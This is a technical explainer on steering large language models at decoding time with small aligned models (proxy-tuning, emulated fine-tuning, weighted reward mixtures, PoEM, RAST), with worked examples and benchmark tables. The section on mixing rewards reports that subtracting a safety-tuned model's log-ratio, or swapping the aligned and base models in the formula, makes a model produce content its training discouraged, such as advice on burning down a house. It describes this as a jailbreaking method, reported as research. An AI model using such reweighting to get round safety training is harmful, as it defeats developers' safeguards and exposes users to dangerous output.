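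If the two base models assign the same probabilities to the next token, the combination should give the same distribution as the small aligned model. The two should differ only where the larger base model predicts something different from the smaller one, for instance at a name or a number. Mitchell and colleagues checked this informally by measuring the total variation distance between the small aligned model and the combination at each token. This distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the Yo-Yo Ma example it is 0.37. In a real response about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, the distance was small for most tokens and large for a few, including part of the calorie count. This is the expected pattern, though one response is weak evidence.

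The regrouped formula also suggests that steering a large model will be no better than using the small aligned model alone when larger general pretraining adds nothing useful to the task, because the correction is then at best harmless. Liu and colleagues found a likely case when they used CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B with extensive further training on code, as the small aligned model. Llama 2 13B steered with it scored 65.7% on a set of Python exercises, while the small code model alone scored 68.9%. This result would be unexpected if one thought of the method only as adding a reward to a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining does not help a model that has already specialised in a domain.

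The correction can also promote nonsense, because it is the same kind of ratio that promoted "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding. Mitchell and colleagues tried setting the ratio to 1 for tokens with low probability under the small aligned model, so that the correction could not promote them.

Both ways of grouping the terms imply the same condition for an exact match with a directly tuned large model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) begins with an identity that holds for any model:

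tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits).

Nobody has tuned the large model, so the difference between its aligned and base logits is unknown, and proxy-tuning substitutes the difference from a small pair. The substitution is exact if alignment would shift the logits of both sizes by the same amounts, apart from a constant. Equivalently, extra size would shift the logits of the base and aligned models by the same amounts. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the formula on models that are supposed to reason from a past date but have already read about later events. It loosens the condition slightly by allowing a strength α, so that the difference between the two large models has to be a fixed multiple of the difference between the small ones. If the relationship is not linear in the logits, exact recovery is not guaranteed for any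 α.

The condition does not require the small pair to come from the same family as the large model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports an experiment that steers Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, combining their predictions byte by byte because the two families have different vocabularies. The combination consistently scored higher than both the large base model and the small instruction-tuned model.

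### Different prompts for the aligned and base models

The three models' contexts contain the same question and the same response so far, but their formatting can differ. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers around the user's turn. A base model hasn't been trained on this format, so the markers may be of little use to it. In the instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the small aligned model its template and both base models the plain prompt. When a prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer:", they put the cue after the marker that closes the user's turn, so that the chat model would treat it as the beginning of its own response. In the code experiments, all three models received the same plain text.

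On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading questions, the chat models also received a system message, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The instructions were to be helpful, respectful and honest, to avoid harmful content, and not to share false information if they didn't know an answer. The base models did not receive this message. Liu and colleagues say it improved the chat models' performance dramatically.

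This changes what the log-ratio measures. If x is the plain prompt and x′ the version with the template and system message, the program computes

log p_S+(v | x′, text so far) − log p_S(v | x, text so far).

The difference now includes the effects of both the instructions and the training. Even two copies of the same model would give a non-zero log-ratio if only one received the system message. The log-ratio still counts as a reward, but in these experiments fine-tuning does not account for all of it.

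### Mixing several rewards

Since the reward enters as a separate term, a program can replace it with a mixture of rewards and change the proportions without training anything. Mitchell and colleagues tried this with helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks something like how to steal a neighbour's guitars. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B with DPO. One learned from comparisons that favoured the more helpful response and the other from comparisons that favoured the more harmless one, both taken from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of dialogues with human judgements. If p_help and p_safe are the resulting models, the mixed reward is

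λ log( p_help / p_S ) + (1 − λ) log( p_safe / p_S ),

where λ = 1 means pure helpfulness and λ = 0 pure harmlessness.

Suppose a reply to the guitar question can begin only with "First" or "Sorry". In this invented example, the small base model gives "First" a probability of 0.8, the helpful model 0.95, the harmless model 0.1 and the large base model 0.7. The combined probability of "First" is then 0.92 at λ = 1, 0.46 at λ = 0.5 and 0.06 at λ = 0. A user can set λ to any value from 0 to 1 and can change it for each conversation.

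When the 7B base model is the starting point, log p_S cancels and the score is λ log p_help + (1 − λ) log p_safe. Up-scaling to 70B adds log p_L − log p_S, the same size correction as before. Mitchell and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic-HH prompts and had GPT-4 judge how helpful the responses were and what fraction were harmful. Changing λ moved each version smoothly between helpfulness and safety. The 70B version was more helpful at a given rate of harmful responses, a Pareto improvement.

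The justification comes from the formula for the optimum. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, work it out for any number of rewards. If each aligned model is optimal for its own reward r_i, with the same base model and the same β, then

log p_i(y | x) = log p_S(y | x) + r_i(x, y)/β − log Z_i(x).

Now take an average of these equations with weights w_i that sum to one. The right-hand side becomes log p_S plus the weighted reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. That is the logarithm of the best model for the weighted reward, so averaging the models' log-probabilities does the same job as averaging the rewards and training again. To steer a large base model with several small aligned ones, Shi and colleagues propose picking the token that maximises

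log p_L(v) − log p_S(v) + Σ_i w_i log p_i(v).

Equal weights on the log-ratios count the rewards equally only if the small models were trained with the same β. A log-ratio recovers r/β, so if one developer trained with β = 0.1 and another with β = 0.5, equal weights would count the first reward five times as heavily as the second.

Shi and colleagues also mixed models that do not share a base model, and the results were less predictable. They combined a 7B model tuned for coding with two 13B models, one tuned for safety and one tuned on general feedback. With about a third of the weight on each, the mixture solved 22% of a set of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45%, slightly more than the 42% that the coding model solved alone, and produced toxic text less often. The weights apply to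 the models' log-probabilities, and a skill does not have to vary in proportion to them.

Weights can also be negative as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues put a weight of 5 on a model tuned for better answers and −4 on one tuned for safer answers. The score from a harmlessness reward model fell from −8.3 for the first model alone to −14.9 for the mixture, which gave enthusiastic suggestions when asked about burning down a house. This required no model trained to be unsafe, because subtracting the log-ratio of a safety-tuned model encourages what its training discouraged. Shi and colleagues point out that swapping p_S+ and p_S in the proxy-tuning formula gives a known method of jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse.

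### Down-scaling

Emulated fine-tuning also allows the opposite combination, which Mitchell and colleagues call down-scaling. It applies the reward from a large pair to a small base model. If p_L+ is the directly tuned large model, the probability of each token is proportional to

p_S(v) × p_L+(v) / p_L(v).

With Llama 2, this means multiplying the 7B base model's probabilities by the ratio between the 70B chat model's and the 70B base model's. Suppose that in the Yo-Yo Ma example the large aligned model gives Paris 0.84, Beijing 0.12 and the year 0.04. Its ratios to the large base model are 2.4, 2.4 and 0.067. Applied to the small base model in the table, they give 0.48 for Paris, 0.48 for Beijing and 0.04 for the year. The down-scaled model would answer with a city, as it should, but would be equally likely to choose Paris or Beijing. The ratios transfer how to respond but not the fact,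 because both large models favor Paris over Beijing by the same factor, which cancels.

Down-scaling is useful only for experiments, and it needs a great deal of memory. The two Falcon models with 180 billion parameters did not even fit together on eight A100 GPUs at the usual 16-bit precision, so Mitchell and colleagues stored them in a compressed 8-bit form that probably had some effect on the quality of the text. Down-scaling fills in the last cell of a comparison between sizes of pretraining and sizes of fine-tuning:

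| | Fine-tuning at 7B | Fine-tuning at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | down-scaled combination |
| Pretraining at 70B | up-scaled combination | Llama 2 70B Chat |

Moving down a column changes only the size of the pretrained model, and moving along a row changes only the size of the model that was fine-tuned. Ordinary training usually changes both at once. Mitchell and colleagues compared the cells and concluded that pretraining at a larger scale mostly makes responses more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly makes them more helpful.

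## Why token-by-token decoding only approximates the target

The decoding formula normalizes probabilities at every token, whereas the theory behind it normalizes them only over complete responses. The resulting text can differ even when the pair of small models has recovered the reward perfectly.

### The target for whole responses

The target for a whole response, p_target(y | x), is p_L(y | x) multiplied by the exponential of the small pair's log-ratio and divided by Z(x). If training made the small aligned model exactly optimal for the developers' reward r, the log-ratio equals r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that constant. The target is then the distribution that perfect training would have given the large model with the same reward and β, whatever the small pair's size.

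To sample from the target one token at a time, a program would need the total probability of all the responses that begin with each candidate token. That is as hopeless as computing Z(x) itself. Mitchell and colleagues instead divide by a separate normaliser at each step,

Z_t = Σ_v p_L(v | s_t) × p_S+(v | s_t) / p_S(v | s_t),

where s_t is the prompt and the response before token t.

Multiplying the decoder's token probabilities together shows what the approximation leaves out. Each token contributes its large-model probability times the small pair's ratio, divided by Z_t. The numerators multiply to give the numerator of the target, so for a response of T tokens

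p_target(y | x) = p_decoder(y | x) × ( Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T ) / Z(x).

The decoder is therefore exact if the product of the normalisers is the same for every response. Otherwise, it gives too little probability to responses with a large product and too much to those with a small one.

Z_t is an average that measures how far alignment raised or lowered the small model's probability for the tokens that the large base model is likely to write next. A value above 1 means that the large base model already tends to write tokens that alignment made more likely.

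### A two-token example

Suppose every response consists of a or b followed by g or h, where g is a good ending and h a bad one. The large base model picks a or b with probability 0.5 each. It then writes g with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. Alignment left the small model's first-token probabilities unchanged and raised the probability of g from 0.5 to 0.8 after either opening. The ratio of the small model's probability after alignment to its probability before is therefore 1 for a and b, 1.6 for g and 0.4 for h.

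| Response | p_L | Ratio | p_L × ratio | Target | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a g | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.486 |
| a h | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| b g | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.154 |
| b h | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.346 |

The products happen to sum to 1, so they are already the target probabilities. Sequences drawn from the target begin with *a* 74% of the time and end in *g* 80% of the time, compared with only 50% and 64% for the decoder. The decoder still improves on the unsteered large model, which ends in *g* half the time.

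The whole error is in the first token. The target and the decoder both assign g probability 0.973 after a and 0.308 after b. The normaliser at the second step is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48 after a, and 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52 after b. The decoder divides by these normalisers but does not use them to weight the first token. Multiplying its first-token probabilities by them would give the target's probabilities, 0.5 × 1.48 = 0.74 for a and 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 for b.

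The decoder also falls short of the target on the training objective. With the log-ratio as the reward, the large base model as the reference and β = 1, the target scores 0, the decoder −0.13 and the unsteered large model −0.22. Because β = 1, the decoder's shortfall of 0.13 equals its KL divergence from the target.

Greedy decoding can make the error worse. If the large base model assigned a probability of 51% to b and 49% to a, a greedy decoder would always write b and then h. The target would give that response a probability of only 19%, compared with 71% for a followed by g.

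Token-by-token decoding is exact if the large and small base models are the same, though it then only reproduces the small aligned model. Replacing p_L with p_S in the formula for Z_t cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the small aligned model's probabilities, which is 1 at every step. In the example, a base model that wrote g half the time after either opening would have a normaliser of 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

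### Expectations about how the text will continue

The small pair's base model is equally likely to reach g from a or b, so the two openings are equally good for it, and the pair's log-ratios favor neither. For the large base model, a is a much better opening, but those log-ratios don't reflect this.

In the token-level theory of Rafailov and colleagues, the values behind the log-ratios depend on how the small base model would continue the text. The log-ratios of a finished response still add up to a total that is correct for a base model of any size, but how that total is divided among the tokens is correct only for the small base model. A decoder has to choose tokens using the individual log-ratios, before it has the total.

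The same problem could arise in arithmetic. Suppose a small model gets a sum wrong whether or not it writes out the steps. Rewarding correct answers then does little to make it start with the steps. A large base model might get the sum right only if it writes them out. The target would favour responses that start with the steps, but the small pair would not steer the decoder towards starting that way.

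Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out the exact value for a KL-penalised problem when the reward comes at the end. It is

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ],

where the average runs over the ways the base model itself would continue from s. For up-scaling, this gives the correct score for a token as

log p_L(v) + log-ratio of v + log F(v),

where F(v) is the average, over the large base model's continuations after v, of the product of all the later ratios. The decoder uses the first two terms and drops the third. In the example, F is 1.48 for a and 0.52 for b. If the continuations came from the small base model instead, F would be 1 for every token and its logarithm would be zero.

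*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward the base model would earn by finishing a partial response. One training method samples responses from the base model and fits the score of every partial response to the final reward. The other fits each score to the average score one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At each decoding step, the method multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the score after adding that token and λ sets the strength of the steering.

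In the two-token example, with λ = 1 and the log-ratio as the reward, a perfect prefix scorer would give 0.33 after *a* and −0.78 after *b*. Controlled decoding would then begin with *a* 75% of the time and end in *g* 81% of the time, compared with 74% and 80% for the target. The small difference arises because controlled decoding averages the reward itself, while the exact value averages exp(r/β) and then takes the logarithm. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF. *Q♯* argues that averaging the reward is a defect, because in some simple problems it leads to too little reward or too large a departure from the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the *Q♯* method scored higher than controlled decoding and had a smaller KL divergence.

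A test in the same paper is structured much like the two-token example. The model must write a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. A pretrained model picks the first node at random and follows that branch to its end, so with five branches it would be right one time in five. *Q♯* and controlled decoding almost eliminated this error. REINFORCE and RPO, which adjust the model's own weights, did no better than chance. A small aligned model trained by either method would therefore have had no useful log-ratio at the first node, the one token that matters.

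A small network can provide the value function for a large model. Zhou, Wang and their co-authors guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a value function of 1 billion parameters. But they trained it on the rewards of the guided model's own continuations, whereas a small pair captures only the rewards expected when the small base model continues the text. Unlike emulated fine-tuning, their training also requires a reward to score the continuations.

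A learned value function has errors of its own. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers agreed with the human choice between two complete dialogue responses about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Steering token by token with these scorers barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, but using them to choose among longer pieces of text worked much better.

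Mudgal and colleagues also applied scorers trained for their smallest model, PaLM 2-XXS, to two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining them. One scorer rewarded longer responses and the other helpful and harmless ones. Both did about as well as best-of-K, which draws K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This suggests that a small model's expected rewards can still be useful for a larger model, but we can't tell how much the mismatch reduced performance without a comparison to a scorer trained for the larger model.

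### Correcting the decoder with weights

The identity that relates the target to the decoder also gives a way to correct the approximation by importance sampling. One can sample many responses from the decoder, weight each by the product of its normalisers, and resample in proportion to the weights. The distribution of the resampled responses approaches the target as the number of decoder samples grows. Z(x) is not needed because it is the same for every response to the prompt.

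Importance sampling can give a few responses nearly all the weight. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the sampling distribution. This divergence may well grow with response length, because errors at individual tokens can accumulate.

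Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the problem by correcting the samples during decoding. The program extends many partial responses, called particles, in parallel and updates their weights at each step. When the weights become too uneven, it drops some low-weight particles and duplicates some high-weight ones. In the two-token example, about 50 of 100 particles start with a and 50 with b. Their weights before the second token are 1.48 and 0.52, so resampling leaves about 74 with a and 26 with b. Drawing the second token then gives about 80 responses that end in g, as the target requires. The method needs more compute because all three models have to process every particle.

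Chan and colleagues show how far the decoder and the target can diverge in a real model. They combined GPT-2's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who fit both descriptions. They generated 200 completions and scored each both by multiplying the two probabilities of the whole completion and by multiplying and normalising at each token. Token-by-token scoring gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A generic word such as "a" is fairly likely after both prompts, so it immediately gets a high token-level score, even if few completions that follow it are likely after both.

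They then compared the scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gave the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-completion scores and 0.090, not distinguishable from zero, for token-by-token scores. However, this is close to a worst case, because the completions are very short and the first word largely determines what can follow.

Their larger experiments used 10 particles and combined either two instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters or one such model with two prompts. The tasks included arithmetic, database queries and sorting words. When they multiplied the models' probabilities, closer approximations to the target usually came with more accurate answers. Their definition of a combination includes p_L × p_S+/p_S, as long as the total over all responses is finite. But these experiments did not divide by a small base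 model's probabilities, and dividing by a weak model may behave quite differently from multiplying two competent ones.

### Combining policies trained on different rewards

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) directly measured the gap between a decoder and its sequence-level target. Its method uses models already trained on other rewards to predict the model that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. Most of the models are versions of Qwen3-0.6B, each trained on a single reward, while the tool-calling experiments use versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained the same way.

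If p_ref is the shared base model, p_k is the model trained on reward k, and the new reward is a sum of the old ones with weights α_k, then the optimum for the new reward is proportional to

p_ref(y | x) × Π_k ( p_k(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )^α_k.

This is the same kind of mixture Shi and colleagues used for several objectives, except that the weights do not have to sum to one. Like emulated fine-tuning, PoEM applies the formula and normalises the result at each token.

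The weights also do not have to be known in advance. Hamidieh and colleagues sample a few responses to each calibration prompt and score them with the new reward. They subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the models' log-ratios, which removes the constants that depend only on the prompt, and then fit the scores as a weighted sum of the log-ratios. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave weights close to those from the full calibration set.

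The predictions were checked against models trained directly on each new reward. The first tests used weighted sums of the original rewards. On mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for shorter responses, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single model could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. When the rewards came from reward models, PoEM recovered 78% to 108% of the gain from direct training.

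With 20 rewards computed from simple features of the text, such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length, PoEM's unadjusted predictions were too weak. Averaging the log-ratios of dissimilar models partly cancels them, whereas GRPO and DPO, the training methods used for these rewards, give updates of similar size whatever the scale of the reward. After Hamidieh and colleagues increased the strength to compensate, the median recovery was between 83% and 100%. Even when the reward was high, the text was not always similar to the trained model's. The prediction was closer to the trained model than the base model was on all 32 combined rewards for the GRPO models, but on only 13 for the DPO models.

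Rewards that were not built from the others were harder to predict. Hamidieh and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted it from the rest. Before decoding, they computed a coverage score, which measures how much of the variation in the left-out model's reward the other models' log-ratios explain on held-out prompts. Among the GRPO models, the median prediction recovered 55% of the gain when coverage was high and 22% when it was low. Increasing the strength could not make up for low coverage.

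Coverage can be better than one would expect from the rewards alone. In a set of ten models trained on varied reward models, nine of the rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the tenth, but nine of the models' log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in the tenth model's log-ratio. Training on different rewards evidently moves the base model in overlapping directions.

The paper also proves that if the weighted log-ratios match the new reward to within ε on every response, apart from a constant for each prompt, the sequence-level mixture has a KL divergence of at most ε²/(2β²) from the optimum. This guarantee does not cover the token-by-token decoder, so an appendix measures the difference between the decoder and the sequence-level mixture. It uses three rewards that combine two, four and eight of the text-feature rewards. For each, Hamidieh and colleagues drew 64 responses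 of up to 96 tokens to each of 16 prompts, then weighted each response by the product of its normalisers to estimate the sequence-level mixture. The "distance" columns give the KL divergence from the directly trained model as a fraction of the base model's, so lower is better.

| Rewards mixed | Strength | KL, decoder to target | Effective share of samples | Distance, decoder | Distance, sequence-level mixture |
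|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The two distributions differed, and the difference grew with more rewards and greater strength. But reweighting changed the average reward by no more than 0.03 standard deviations, and the sequence-level mixture was further from the directly trained model in all six settings, significantly in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at each token is not what limits PoEM with these models.

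A better approximation to the target can be a worse imitation of a trained model, because the sequence-level mixture is optimal for the reward that the log-ratios imply, while real training may not reach any optimum. The estimates are also weaker at high strength, where an effective share of 0.11 leaves about seven useful responses out of 64. Features such as vocabulary diversity build up gradually over a response, so early tokens probably constrain the rest of the response less than they do in the physicist example.

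The result may not hold when a small pair steers a large model, because all the models in each PoEM mixture share one base. With a single trained model at full weight and a strength of 1, every normaliser would be 1 and the decoder would be exact. PoEM's normalisers vary only because it mixes several models or changes the strength. In up-scaling, the normalisers vary because the small and large base models assign different probabilities to the next token, and none of the PoEM experiments test this.

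The same measurement would be easy to make for up-scaling. A program that steers Llama 2 70B with the 7B pair already has the probabilities to compute Z_t at every token, so researchers would only need to record the normalisers, reweight the sampled responses, and compare both the original and reweighted responses with those of the 70B chat model. A steered model's benchmark scores alone don't show how much of its error comes from normalising at each token and how much, if any, comes from the small pair's reward.

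## What the large model gains and what it does not

Most evidence about the method comes from the quality of the steered model's responses, which looks better or worse depending on the model used for comparison. The large base model is easy to beat because it often fails to answer the question at all. The small aligned model is a harder and more useful baseline, because anyone using the method already has it and could run it alone with much less compute.

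### Pretraining size and fine-tuning size

Mitchell and colleagues measured improvement over the small aligned model. They used 256 prompts from Anthropic-HH, such as requests for film recommendations, and 256 from ELI5, a collection of questions about science, history and everyday life from a Reddit forum. For each prompt, they generated responses from the small aligned model, the large aligned model, and the up-scaled and down-scaled combinations in each of the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response. To measure helpfulness, it also estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

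The team rescaled the factuality and helpfulness scores so that the small aligned model scored 0 and the large aligned model scored 1. Averaged over the three model families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling scored nearly 0.7 for factuality. It also improved helpfulness, but by less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality.

The Llama 1 comparison is a little uneven because the large aligned model, the largest Vicuna, had 33 billion parameters, about half as many as the 65B base model that the small pair steered. Errors were also fairly rare. In one test with Llama 2, the up-scaled model made about 0.3 per prompt.

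All of these results depend on GPT-4's judgement, which the researchers checked on 100 ELI5 responses from Falcon-40B-Instruct. They chose that model because GPT-4 found factual errors in about half of its responses. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a response contained any error only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

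If both judges were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time and the human raters about 70%. If their mistakes were independent, some of the agreements were wrong, and the figures fall to about 86% and 65%. Either way, GPT-4 looks like the better fact-checker, although the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves. The check covered whether a response contained an error, while the main experiment counted errors. Counting errors favours responses that make fewer claims. For helpfulness, Mitchell and colleagues relied on earlier studies that compared GPT-4's preferences with people's.

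### Proxy-tuning Llama 2 to follow instructions

Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B and 70B with the 7B base and chat models and measured improvement over the large base models on established benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model. GSM8K tests school arithmetic. ToxiGen prompts list hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the model's continuation is also hateful. TruthfulQA has 817 misleading questions, which the team asked both as multiple choice and as open questions. An open answer counts as correct if two trained classifiers find it both true and informative.

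The paper's main result is that steering closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model. The scores in its table give an average of 87%, and the share closed varies widely by task. In the table below, all scores are percentages, and lower is better only for ToxiGen. The last two columns give the share of the gap closed by the 7B chat model alone and by the steered model.

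| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B chat | Steered 70B | 70B chat | Gap closed, 7B chat | Gap closed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 91% | 97% |
| GSM8K, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 32% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 52% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 107% | 121% |

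The 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap on average, so most of the headline 88% comes from having an aligned model of any size. Combining it with the 70B base model adds about 11 points. This gain is real, since the steered model beats the 7B chat model on every task where the 7B model leaves room for improvement.

The base model's low scores are also a poor measure of what it knows. When asked how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, Llama 2 13B just answers "$16". The steered version works through the eggs eaten and the eggs baked into muffins, and gets the correct answer of $18. Some of the gain on GSM8K must come simply from writing out the steps.

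Steering does least well on GSM8K and multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On both, it closes less of the gap at 70B than at 13B (53% compared with 77% on GSM8K, and 65% compared with 82% on TruthfulQA). The 70B chat model evidently gained something from its own training that a 7B pair cannot transfer, and on GSM8K this leaves a gap of almost 20 percentage points.

Open-ended TruthfulQA is the one task where steering beats direct tuning. The steered 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and was informative almost as often. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that steering leaves intact. This is plausible, since researchers have seen fine-tuning reduce performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. But the chat model leads by nine points on the multiple-choice version, which uses the same questions.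 If steering had preserved more knowledge, one would expect the steered model to do better on both versions.

The method's success with Llama 2, a 2023 model, may not carry over to every later model. In a 2026 comparison, it closed about 49% of the gap for OLMo 2 models and 65% for Qwen 3 models.

### Code and single tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried small models with narrower training. For code, the small aligned model was CodeLlama-7B-Python. The benchmarks were CodexEval, which has 164 Python functions to complete, and 200 data-science problems from DS-1000. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. For trivia and arithmetic, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the training questions of TriviaQA and GSM8K.

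| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B tuned | Steered 70B | 70B tuned | Gap closed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

On code, the steered 70B model scored only slightly higher than the small 7B code model on CodexEval and lower on DS-1000. The steered 13B model scored lower than the 7B model on both, by more than ten points on DS-1000. A user would usually have done better to run the 7B code model alone.

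The regrouped formula, which starts from the small aligned model and adds log p_L − log p_S as a correction for size, helps explain this. The correction compares two general models that lack the extra training on code. Suppose, in an invented example, that a line of code needs one function, but a similar and more common function is an easy mistake. The small code model gives the right function 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. The small base model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the large base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The correction therefore multiplies the right function's probability by 0.75 and the wrong one's by 1.17. After normalization, the steered model gives the wrong function 0.56 and the right one 0.44, so the correction brings back a mistake that the small code model had learned to avoid.

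Liu and colleagues' explanation, that general pretraining does little for a specialised model, seems incomplete. Size clearly helps with code, since the directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2% of the CodexEval problems and the directly tuned 7B model solved 68.9%. The benefit seems to appear when the large model is itself trained on code, so comparing two models without that training cannot show it. In terms of the exact-match condition, extra size shifts the code models' logits differently from the base models' logits.

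On TriviaQA, steering nearly matches full fine-tuning of the 70B model, but full fine-tuning is a weak target there. Liu and colleagues also tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and it scored 75.3%, 12 points above full fine-tuning. Steering closes 58% of the gap between the untuned model and the LoRA-tuned one. On GSM8K, LoRA also beat steering at 70B, with 63.0%, but at 13B it scored only 32.4%, well below the steered model's 43.9%. For people who can train the large model, doing so will often work better than steering, although the advantage depends on the task and the model's size.

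The choice of small pair also matters a great deal. On GSM8K, the 70B model scored 53.9% with the pair trained on arithmetic but only 32.0% with the chat pair. A steered model can copy the training format exactly and still get the arithmetic wrong. On the question about duck eggs, the 13B model steered by the arithmetic pair laid out its solution just as the training examples do, but wrote that 13 − 28 = 15 and answered 30.

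### Transferring long reasoning

Reasoning models are a harder test of steering. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, or by fine-tuning on text from another reasoning model. Steering has to sustain it over thousands of tokens, whereas a polite tone or an answer format can be settled early.

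Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, steered Qwen2.5 base models with smaller models from the same family. The small aligned models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no supervised stage between. The formula is that of proxy-tuning, with a strength of 1. The table shows the 32B base model steered by a 14B pair, with the average percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each problem. (The base model had only one attempt, under greedy decoding.)

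| Benchmark | 32B base | 14B trained | Steered 32B | 32B trained | Gap closed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% |

Steering closed 85% of the gap on average, while the 14B reasoning model alone would have closed 65%. The benefit of combining the models is clearer with a 7B pair. The steered 32B model closed 63% of the gap, compared with 30% for the 7B reasoning model alone, and outscored that model on all six benchmarks. Steering with a 1.5B pair closed about a quarter of the gap, though Ouyang and colleagues think a mismatch in prompts lowered the result.

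The results were weakest on AIME, a difficult high-school competition. The set has only 30 problems, so the base model's 3.3% is a single correct answer and the size of the gap is uncertain. The steered model can evidently find many of the same solutions as the directly trained one, but less reliably. It matched or beat the directly trained model on every benchmark when a problem counted as solved if any of several sampled answers was right, but it stayed clearly behind on the two competition sets, AIME and AMC, when the most common answer had to be right.

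Ouyang and colleagues also tested the method's assumption that training shifts the logits of small and large models in the same way. They recorded the shifts at every token of 50 responses and measured how closely the directions matched between sizes. Steering closed more of the gap when the directions matched more closely. The comparison covers only a few pairs of models, but it suggests that someone could measure this match before relying on a small pair, if a directly trained larger model is available.

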